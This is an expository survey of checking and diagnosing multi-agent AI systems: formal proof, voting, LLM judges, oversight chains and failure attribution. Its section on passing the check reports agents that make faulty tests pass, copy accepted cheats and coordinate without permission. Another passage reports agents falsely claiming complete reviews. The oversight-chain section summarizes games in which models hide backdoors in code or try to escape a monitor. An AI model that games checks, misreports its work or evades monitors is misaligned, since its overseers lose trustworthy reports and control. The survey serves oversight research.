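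A large project has far too many statements for people to check them all, so in Prove2Me a person checks only the main goal, the definitions it uses and a few milestones. Agents can add other statements freely, because a badly chosen one can't make the kernel accept a false proof of the goal. To help people who don't read Lean, a separate agent translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the source, and the person compares the translation with the source. *M2F* (2026) also leaves the final decision to a human expert, because models that review statements may share the weaknesses of the model that wrote them.

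The largest test of this approach came in August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which says that $x^n + y^n = z^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. With Prove2Me, they finished in 11 days. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean. People wrote only one line of Lean, which stated the goal.

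Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before any of them tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, describes a false lemma that passed one agent's review. A second agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. Lean's kernel would have rejected any proof of the lemma, but the second review saved agents from wasting time attempting one.

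When Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, the agents described it as pending an independent recheck. The platform checks each proof separately, against only the statements it relies on, so if theorem A relied on B and B relied on A, both could pass even though neither was proved. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, then built them as a single project, which can't contain circular dependencies. It also ran a tool called comparator to confirm that the final statement was the intended one, and ran nanoda, a second kernel written independently of the first.

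A second kernel is useful because the first can have bugs. *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Ramana Kumar discovered that a malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of anything, even when people checked the result with comparator. Nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* quotes the Lean team as saying that the fault was in the software, not in Lean's underlying theory. The team had a fix ready one hour after the report. Ordinary proofs were very unlikely to trigger the bug by accident, but the risk is greater with agents that try anything the checker might accept.

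Verified software can also fail in places that its proofs don't cover. A post on kirancodes.me describes two bugs in and around lean-zip, a zip library with proofs in Lean. One was a memory error in Lean's supporting software, which a 156-byte file could trigger. The other was in code that used a file's stated size without checking it. A commenter in the forum thread *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026) quotes the post's conclusion that both bugs were outside the scope of the proofs.

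Formal proof used to be too slow for most purposes. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) starts from a 2005 estimate of 40 hours per textbook page and assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. At that rate, the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof would have taken people 132,800 hours, whereas GPT-6 Astra took 17. This comparison overstates the saving somewhat, because it sets hours of human labor against elapsed time. A commenter on the post puts the computing cost at one or two million dollars, but smaller projects can be very cheap. Chen and colleagues report that six agents formalized a textbook in 13 days on two consumer subscriptions costing about $400.

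For most work that people delegate to agents, writing the formal statement is now probably harder than proving it. It is easy to formalize "Every refund equals the amount the customer paid", but not "Switch providers without upsetting customers".

### Voting on a million small steps

In voting, several agents do the same subtask independently, and the system accepts the answer that gets enough votes. This requires no reference or formal statement. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built MAKER, which splits a task into the smallest possible steps and holds a vote on each one (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*).

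MAKER collects answers to a step until one of them is $k$ votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. The odds that the right answer wins are then

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k \text{ to } 1$$

At $p = 0.99$, the odds that an answer with a two-vote lead is correct are $99^2$, or 9,801 to 1. Requiring this lead on each of the 100 subtasks above raises the chance of a perfect run from 37% to 99% and takes just over two answers per subtask on average.

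For a task with $s$ steps and a target probability $t$ of getting them all right, the lead has to be at least

$$k_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(t^{-1/s} - 1\right)}{\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)} \right\rceil$$

where the outer brackets mean rounding up. With $p = 0.99$ and $t = 0.95$, a task of 100 steps needs a lead of two votes, and a task of a million steps needs only four. The required lead grows so slowly because each extra vote multiplies the odds by 99. If agents are right only 90% of the time, a million steps need a lead of eight. At $p = 0.5$ or below, the formula gives no lead that would be enough.

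Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg for intermediate moves. The player moves one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1$ = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, the leading models of 2025 nearly always failed with more than about six disks.

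Each agent made one move. It received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model even at the time. An answer needed a lead of three votes to win, so the system collected more than three million answers. It made no mistakes in over a million moves.

The formula assumes independent errors, and Meyerson and colleagues tried to make this roughly true. Their harness discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, even if software could have repaired it. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Such answers were rare, so discarding them barely changed the overall error rate. But it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, which voting has trouble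 correcting. Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason.

The steps have to be small because the votes have to match exactly. If each agent made 1,000 moves at $p = 0.99$, it would get the whole sequence right about once in 23,000 attempts. According to the paper's formulas, the total cost would be more than 10,000 times that of voting on single moves. Small steps also let each agent work without the earlier history. *LEAD* (2026), which tests one-step agents on the same puzzle and one other, points out that this prevents errors from accumulating in the context.

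Few real tasks suit voting this well. Agents could vote on whether the new payment provider counts in cents, but they couldn't vote this way on the refund code, because two correct programs are rarely identical. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could decide which answers are equivalent, but the check would then depend on a model's opinion again. Voting also can't correct a bad brief. If ten history workers had received the brief that left out the cents, they would probably all have voted for dollars.

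The experiment also left out planning, because the prompt supplied the strategy. A short program can solve the puzzle without a language model. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues had some agents propose ways to split a problem and others vote on the proposals, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided into small enough steps.

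### Where in the tree to check

An orchestrator can have work checked as soon as each worker finishes, after each merge or only at the root. The earlier example of 100 subtasks shows the difference, assuming that checks never make mistakes. If only the root checks and it can't tell which part is wrong, the whole run has to be repeated until everything is right. That takes 2.7 runs on average, or about 273 subtasks' worth of work. If every worker has its own check, agents redo only the faulty parts, and the total is about 101 subtasks plus the checks. Checking each worker therefore takes less work overall unless a check takes more than about 1.7 times as much work as the subtask itself. The advantage is smaller if the root can locate faults, as Carlini's harness could.

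Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, compared early and late checks in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into prose and a reviewer checked the text for consistency. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures right after the first step. They then counted how many errors survived in the final reports:

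| Check | Errors that survived | Reports without any of the errors | Quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 18.6% | 4.16 |
| After the last agent only | 58.4% | 20.0% | 4.44 |
| After every handoff | 16.2% | 68.6% | 3.93 |

The check was ordinary software that compared numbers with reference figures. It ran after every handoff and caught 75.4% of the errors at the first one. Checks at the two later handoffs raised the total only to 76.9%. Quality fell mainly because agents removed a wrong figure without putting in the right one in 87 of 266 corrections.

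The comparison put the final check at a disadvantage because no agent came after it to correct the errors it found. A system that sent the report back for repair might have done much better. The first check also had an advantage, since every error was already there when it ran. Another of Singh and Pawar's experiments measured only detection and gives better evidence for checking early. Similar software found 91.9% of the errors in the researcher's notes but 67.1% of those in the final reports. By the final report, a wrong cost figure might have become a percentage change in a sentence about supply chains.

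Checking each worker's output separately misses parts that pass alone but fail together, such as Carlini's pairs of files or the two halves of the 20-cent refund. If ten pairs of subtasks each have a 2% chance of not fitting together, at most 82% of runs succeed, even when every subtask is correct on its own. An orchestrator can't test every combination, because 100 workers form 4,950 pairs. It has to identify which parts depend on each other and test them together at the first point in the hierarchy where both are available, which is the root for the refund code and the payment history.

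Checks also use resources that could go to the work itself. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a mathematical model in which the check and one retry draw on the same token budget as the work. In this model, a check is certain to help only if the agent, the check and the retry together fail no more often than an agent that uses all the tokens for its own work. A verifier that catches most errors may therefore still not be worth using if it needs many tokens.

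*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) models agents that influence each other while a few of them receive corrections. In this model, strong corrections that arrive late can make the group's beliefs swing back and forth instead of settling. The paper's tests of this effect on factual questions were inconclusive, so it's unclear how much it matters in practice.

The root still needs to run its own check after the workers and sub-orchestrators have run theirs, because only the root is sure to have the owner's original instruction. The others compare work with briefs that may have left something out. In the payment move, the root's trial purchase, refund and renewal take little effort and test what the owner asked for.

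## Checking work with another model

The root can test the finished payment move with a trial refund, but most of the work along the way has no test. If the records sub-orchestrator writes a plan for moving 60,000 customers, ordinary software can check that the plan mentions every customer group, but not whether it includes a believable way to undo the move if it fails. That second check needs a judge, which is a language model used as a verifier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends judges for questions like this that depend on context. It advises against using them to find exact rule violations, because a model's answers vary and a simple program's would not.

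To check research notes, summaries, designs or briefs, an orchestrator has to read them itself or have another model read them.

### What the judge can see

A judge can look at the product, the log of the agent's actions or the agent's own report. The report is the shortest and least reliable of these.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 models to review collections of files, for example in a security audit. Every collection fit in the models' context windows, and a file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs (more than half of all runs), the final response was misleading, either by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete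 review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that covered every file.

Requiring agents to delegate to subagents improved coverage, but most of the reviews that were still incomplete came with misleading reports. Smyth and colleagues also cite documentation for Claude Opus 5 in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass subagents' claims on to users without verifying them. In a hierarchy, a worker's false claim could reach the root agent this way.

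Logs are better evidence, but judges can misread them. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gave judges the logs of customer-service agents, some of which had falsely claimed success, such as by reporting a refund that wasn't in the database. Advani scored each judge by how often it found a random false success more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. None of the five judges scored above 0.65 with any of the prompts tested, even when the prompt included the full task specification. The judges apparently took confident closing statements as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word patterns scored 0.83 on new tasks, but it had learned from labeled examples of the same kind of work, which a new system may not have. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models might do better.

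Judges can also miss damage that happens alongside the requested work. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested judges on long runs of agents using computers, and the judges recognized harmful side effects less often than any other type of failure. In the payment move, a judge might confirm that the saved cards had moved but overlook the step where the worker deleted the only backup.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes judges that can use tools to gather evidence from passive ones, which are limited to the material they receive. The judge in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) can run code and open a research project's logs and data files, so it finds failures that the project's final report doesn't show. It has to support each problem it reports with something checkable, such as a line number or an exact value.

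Even with tools, a judge may not act on what it finds. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that had to decide whether an agent had successfully moved some customer data. The judge counted the new rows, inspected individual records and found strong evidence of success. But its prompt mentioned an expert who believed the move had failed, so the judge deferred and answered no. An orchestrator could reduce this risk by having the judge record its findings before it sees anyone else's opinion, including the worker's report.

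### Two judges with the same blind spots

A second judge helps most if its errors are independent of the first judge's, meaning that one judge missing a fault doesn't change the probability that the other misses it too. If each judge independently misses 20% of faults, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faults get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 20% still get past both, and the second judge adds nothing.

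Most pairs of judges are somewhere in between. If each judge misses a fault with probability $p$ and the correlation between their errors is $\varphi$, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \varphi\,p(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $\varphi = 0.39$, about 10% of faults are missed by both judges, two and a half times as many as if the judges were independent.

The 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information as $k$ correlated ones:

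$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

These nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if the judges were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

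People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these apparent errors may be reasonable readings. But Kohli found about the same number of effective judges when the models had to pick the better of two responses.

Using models from different companies helps less than it might seem, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which probably explains part of the difference. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines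 AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Better judges may therefore miss fewer faults, but other good judges are more likely to miss the same ones.

LLM judges can also share a bias in what they focus on. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that LLM judges' ratings of a model's behavior moved toward the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behavior didn't. Averaging over more judges doesn't remove a bias they all share.

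### Judging one's own work

Developers often use the same model as worker and judge, but it may favor its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a test on medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced this effect by only about 8%, so hiding that information would hardly have helped. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favor models from their own family and models that behave similarly.

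A judge may pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right, rather than because it favors its own work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation on questions where the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than the alternative. They replaced the judge's answer with a similarly bad one from another model and had the judge compare again. On one set of tasks, Llama 3.1 8B preferred its own worse answer 39.1% of the time and other models' worse answers 32.3% of the time, so only the remaining 6.8 points could be due to whose answer it was.

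Over 37,448 comparisons, the judges' difficulty with the questions accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The remaining self-preference was real and tended to be stronger in larger models. Its cause is disputed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) summarizes two proposals, that models recognize their own writing or that they favor any text they find predictable.

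If the refunds worker didn't realize that amounts had to be in cents, a judge running on the same model may not realize it either, regardless of who wrote the code. Running a trial refund or checking the provider's documentation would help the judge more than hiding the worker's identity.

### Chains of oversight

No person can read the work of 100 agents, and neither can a single orchestrator. A chain of oversight is supposed to make this unnecessary. If every orchestrator checks the agents directly below it, the person at the top only has to check the root. The argument depends on three premises:

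- Each level can check the one below.
- Errors don't accumulate from level to level.
- No level works against the check.

Some researchers hope to use a similar chain to control AI systems more capable than any trusted overseer. A trusted model would check a slightly stronger one, which would then be trusted to check a stronger one still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well this would work if the stronger model tried to defeat the check. They had models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent:

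| Game | What the opponent tries to do | Who oversees | Estimated success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Eliminate the other players without being identified | Five villagers, who discuss and vote | 13.5% |
| Debate | Win the judge over to its assigned answer | A judge, who hears two debaters on opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a program that still passes its tests | A reviewer of the code | 10.0% |
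| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | A monitor that tries to prevent the escape | 9.4% |

The gap is in Elo points, from a chess rating system in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about 10 games in 11. Engels and colleagues took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They measured how skill in each game, as overseer and as opponent, rose with the general rating. The percentages are projections from these trends, using the best number of levels for each game. A judge that guessed in Debate would be right half the time, so 51.7% is only slightly better than chance.

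Adding levels makes each gap smaller and each check easier. But a chain succeeds only if every check does, so the success rates multiply. Suppose the final opponent is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. If the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage against an equally able opponent, one check succeeds 9% of the time, a chain of two 25% and a chain of four 33%. The rate starts to fall at five checks. If the game gives neither side an advantage, one check succeeds 1.0% of the time and a chain of two 0.8%.

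More levels therefore help when an overseer would usually beat an opponent of equal ability. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gained more from general ability than opponents did, so the best number of levels rose with the gap. In Backdoor Code, where opponents gained more, two levels were best for a middle range of gaps and one level was best for large gaps.

These success rates are much too pessimistic for honest mistakes, since a worker converting payment records isn't trying to escape from anyone. The models were also from 2025 or earlier, and they misbehaved only because their prompts told them to. Engels and colleagues measured only single checks, and dependencies between the steps of a whole chain could make the real rates higher or lower.

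There are also reasons to think that each level can check the one below. Checking is often easier than doing, as with counting the rows that a migration produced. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 experiment in which weaker models managed to oversee stronger agents when developers arranged several monitors in layers or in sequence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which judges were less accurate after hearing one advocate, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, than after hearing two advocates on opposite sides. An orchestrator that reads a single worker's handoff is much like a judge who hears one advocate, so it could ask a second agent to argue against the handoff.

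The premise about errors is harder to defend, because correcting errors can hide where they come from. If the records sub-orchestrator keeps repairing the history worker's output, the root sees only good handoffs and may trust that worker with a job that nobody checks. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) simulates this effect. In chains where corrected work fed the next layer, its measure of how much correction hid rose from 1.77 to 2.20 per layer over five layers. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in real systems.

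### When agents work to pass the check

An agent may work against a check only to pass it, without any plan to escape. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task as intended. In a July 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work in isolation cooperated without permission, apparently to learn how they were scored.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with about 20,000 agents, that tested whether this behavior spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

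Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code that labeled each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison could be misleading by itself, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably tempts its teammates too. So Vaid also planted cheats in the record. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

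GPT-5.6-luna's cheating rate was already 44% without a cheat in the record, largely because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. This sentence only described the check, but it weakened an explicit rule against cheating. Among agents that worked alone and read the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members that had an empty record and didn't read it.

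Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the copying rate fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 (34%) of the 172 agents that then saw one also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy because acceptance acts as permission and because the code shows them a method that passes the test. A rejection withdraws the permission but leaves the method available to copy. Removing rejected cheats from the record might therefore work better, but Vaid didn't test this.

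Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% after the same warning if the cheat was already labeled as accepted in the record.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but warnings kept it to 12%. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbors had, so copying can't explain all of the cheating.

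Cheating carried over only weakly to new agents. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a second problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. A hierarchy that starts a new worker for each task may therefore limit the spread, as long as the new worker can't read the old cheats. These results all come from tasks that an honest agent couldn't pass. Agents probably cheat less when correct work passes.

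Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, give a formula for when cheating spreads. Suppose each agent sees $k$ passing submissions from the agent before it. It adopts a cheat with probability $\theta$ if exactly one of them contains it, and it passes honestly with probability $u$ if none does. While cheats are rare, each step then multiplies their share of the passing work by

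$$R = \frac{k\theta}{u}$$

With $k = 5$ and $\theta = 0.1$, cheating dies out on an easy task ($u = 0.8$) because $R$ is about 0.6. On a hard task ($u = 0.4$), $R$ is 1.25 and cheating spreads because there is less honest work to dilute it.

Their experiments started with coding agents that had learned during training to cheat. When these agents acted as planners, some of the agents carrying out their plans cheated too, so a brief can also spread cheating down a hierarchy. Several orchestrators gave more work to the cheating coder than to an honest version of it because the cheating coder had more passes on its record. When another agent merged the work of several coders, cheats sometimes remained in the result, but almost never if an honest coder had also passed. Which models copied cheats also depended on the setup. In these experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 often copied them and GPT-5.5 hardly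 ever did, roughly the reverse of what Vaid found with other models from the same companies.

Separate verifiers blocked most of the cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most verifiers let more cheats through when they were told the code had passed its tests.

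## Finding which agent caused a failure

Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step that caused a run to fail, so that the developer knows what to fix. "Caused" can mean at least three things, and the agent responsible can be different under each one.

### Three ways to assign blame

Suppose the payment move goes live and the new provider charges 300 customers who had paused their subscriptions. The log contains three mistakes:

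1. The records sub-orchestrator told the subscriptions worker to "move the active subscriptions", without mentioning paused ones.
2. The worker moved everything that the old provider listed as active, which included paused subscriptions. It ignored the pause dates in the records. The sub-orchestrator accepted the result.
3. The root, which was responsible for testing renewals before launch, merged everything after a trial renewal for one ordinary customer.

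The error first appeared in the sub-orchestrator's vague brief. To find out which correction would have changed the outcome, the developer adds "leave out paused subscriptions" to that brief and reruns the move from there. In four of five reruns, the worker still relies on the old provider's list and the customers still get charged. When the developer instead corrects the worker's selection, the move succeeds in all five reruns. By this test the worker caused the failure, although the root should have caught the error.

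Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, use the second meaning. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected. The mistake is a decisive error if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

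This definition assumes that the later steps are also corrected. The vague brief is then decisive, because a worker that made no further mistakes would have followed the clearer brief. The reruns gave a different result because they used the same worker, which could still make mistakes. Two papers on finding "the decisive error" can therefore attribute the same failure to different agents.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule closer to the third meaning. The researchers blame the step at which failure became inevitable, and they treat a mistake as recoverable while an agent responsible for checking it can still do so. This rule selects the root. The prompt in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) gives preference to the first step where an agent had enough information to proceed correctly but didn't. This selects the worker, because it had the pause dates.

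Sometimes no agent caused the failure, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against assuming that one did. If the harness had cut the pause dates out of the worker's input, the developer would need to fix the harness.

### Common kinds of failure

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a list of 14 failure types. They derived it from 150 runs, according to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026). Three people independently labeled 15 runs and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The types form three groups: faults in the system's design or instructions (a little over 40% of the failures), misunderstandings between agents (about a third), and missing or faulty checks (a little under a quarter).

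These shares come from systems that were weak by current standards. One system, HyperAgent, failed on 74.7% of the tasks in a software benchmark. Some failure types also depend on how the agents share information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that three types, including losing the conversation history and repeating steps, don't arise when each agent holds its own context. Most hierarchies give each agent its own context, but keeping information private causes other problems.

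*MAESTRO* (2026) reports that different models fail in characteristic ways, so a system's typical failures may change when its developer switches models. Many failed runs in its experiments finished without an error message.

Later studies also disagree about how often the orchestrator is at fault. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* attributes up to 79% of failures to it, whereas Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute 18–29% to orchestrators and planners and roughly half to agents that browse the web, edit code or do similar work. The studies used different systems and labels. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* classified every failure as either planning or tool use. Its orchestrators also sometimes noticed a worker's error and replanned, which gave them more chances to make the final mistake.

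A failure type doesn't establish a cause either. The MAST analysis found verification failures in many successful runs too.

### Asking a model to find the culprit

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also built Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm had assembled 126 of the teams, each for a single task, and their runs lasted at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team with an orchestrator, and lasted up to 130 steps. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, labeling the responsible agent and the decisive step. They were initially unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

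The study then tested three ways for a model, mainly GPT-4o, to find the culprit. It could read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the mistake. These are the average accuracies over the two kinds of system, with and without access to the task's correct answer:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
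| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole log helped the model identify the agent that caused the failure, probably because it could compare the agents' behavior. But even the best method for finding the responsible step was barely better than guessing, and on the longest logs all three methods had close to 0% accuracy.

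The results were more useful when combined across runs. On the Magentic-One runs, all three methods correctly identified the web browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures. A developer deciding which agent to improve first may not need an accurate diagnosis of every run.

Methods from 2026 do much better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which works backward from the visible failure. It reconstructs which steps used information from which earlier ones, then marks where an error entered, spread or was corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same attempt without progress. A model then picks, from at most four candidates, the step whose repair would most plausibly have prevented the failure.

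Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, treat a run as a tree of calls instead of one long conversation. Their filter, DuoTrace, learns from successful runs what normal steps look like. It then selects the most unusual 20% of steps in a failed run and passes them to a judge, together with the steps directly above and below them in the tree. The correct step was among the selected 20% in 91% of the Magentic-One runs and 98% of the others. The table compares both methods on Who&When with FAMAS, an older method that reruns the failed task many times and looks for suspicious actions statistically:

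| Method | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAMAS | 62.1% | 41.4% | 55.6% | 23.8% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| DuoTrace with a judge called CORRECT | 72.4% | 31.0% | 72.2% | 58.7% |

FAMAS has the best step accuracy on the longer runs, but it needs the correct answer to the task, which a developer often doesn't have. In the Magentic-One columns, one run changes a score by 1.7 points, so small differences mean little. EMFA beat the previous best method in its own comparison by two runs.

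High scores on other benchmarks can also mislead, because simple rules sometimes find the labeled step without any diagnosis. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a benchmark of 12,326 runs that succeeded until its creators inserted an error. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in one part of the benchmark, the insertion removed the agent's written reasoning from all later steps. Picking the last step with reasoning therefore finds the error 99.7% of the time in that part.

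### Correcting a step and running it again

A log can show that a mistake and a failure happened in the same run, but not that the mistake caused the failure. EMFA's final step only has a model predict what would have happened if the mistake had been corrected, whereas a replay method makes the correction and lets the agents continue.

*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step, reruns everything after it and holds the step responsible if at least one of several replacements leads to success. The danger is that the agents might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Suppose a rerun has a 28% chance of success even when nothing is corrected. With five useless replacements, the chance that at least one of them appears to fix the run is

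$$1 - 0.72^5 \approx 0.81$$

The 28% is realistic. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured 27.7% when they restarted failed runs at random steps without changing anything. They therefore compare each correction with a placebo, in which the agent's original action is replayed from the same point. Each version runs five times, and the score is the difference:

$$\text{causal repair} = \frac{\text{successes with the correction}}{5} - \frac{\text{successes with the original action}}{5}$$

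The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online retailer. In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, but its email lacked required content. Seven of the 13 models that diagnosed this run rewrote the email so that the agent succeeded in all five reruns. With the original email, it succeeded in only one of five, so these rewrites scored a causal repair of 80 points. Another model changed the previous step, a refund. The agent then failed every rerun, whereas it succeeded in three of five with the original refund, so this change scored −60.

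Over 62 failed runs, the best model, Grok 4.7, averaged 51.3 points, but the differences between the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably. For five of the runs, no model found a repair that worked. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of runs, more often than any other model, yet it ranked eighth in causal repair. Locating a mistake and knowing how to fix it are partly separate skills, and a benchmark that only compares the chosen step with a labelled one measures only the ability to locate the mistake.

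Replay helped less in experiments by Chen, Wang and colleagues, where the aim was to match experts' labels. An agent that could rerun the system from a suspected step found the labeled step 33.3% of the time, compared with 30.3% for one that could only study the log.

Canale and Soulis could restore the exact state before any step because their simulated shop always responds the same way. A real payment provider can't take back an email or a charge, so a developer would need a test copy of the shop. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses a kind of replay that avoids rerunning the whole task. It keeps the earlier steps fixed, edits only the model's input at one decision, and compares the model's choices with and without the edit. For the paused subscriptions, the developer could clarify the brief and check only which records the worker selects next. If it still selects the paused ones, the vague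 wording probably wasn't the main problem.

### Why deep trees are harder to diagnose

Canale and Soulis tested single agents, whose runs averaged 66 steps. If each of the 111 agents in the earlier 100-worker tree takes 30 steps, the log has 3,330 steps. Testing each step with five replays, each covering half the run on average, would take as much work as 8,325 complete runs.

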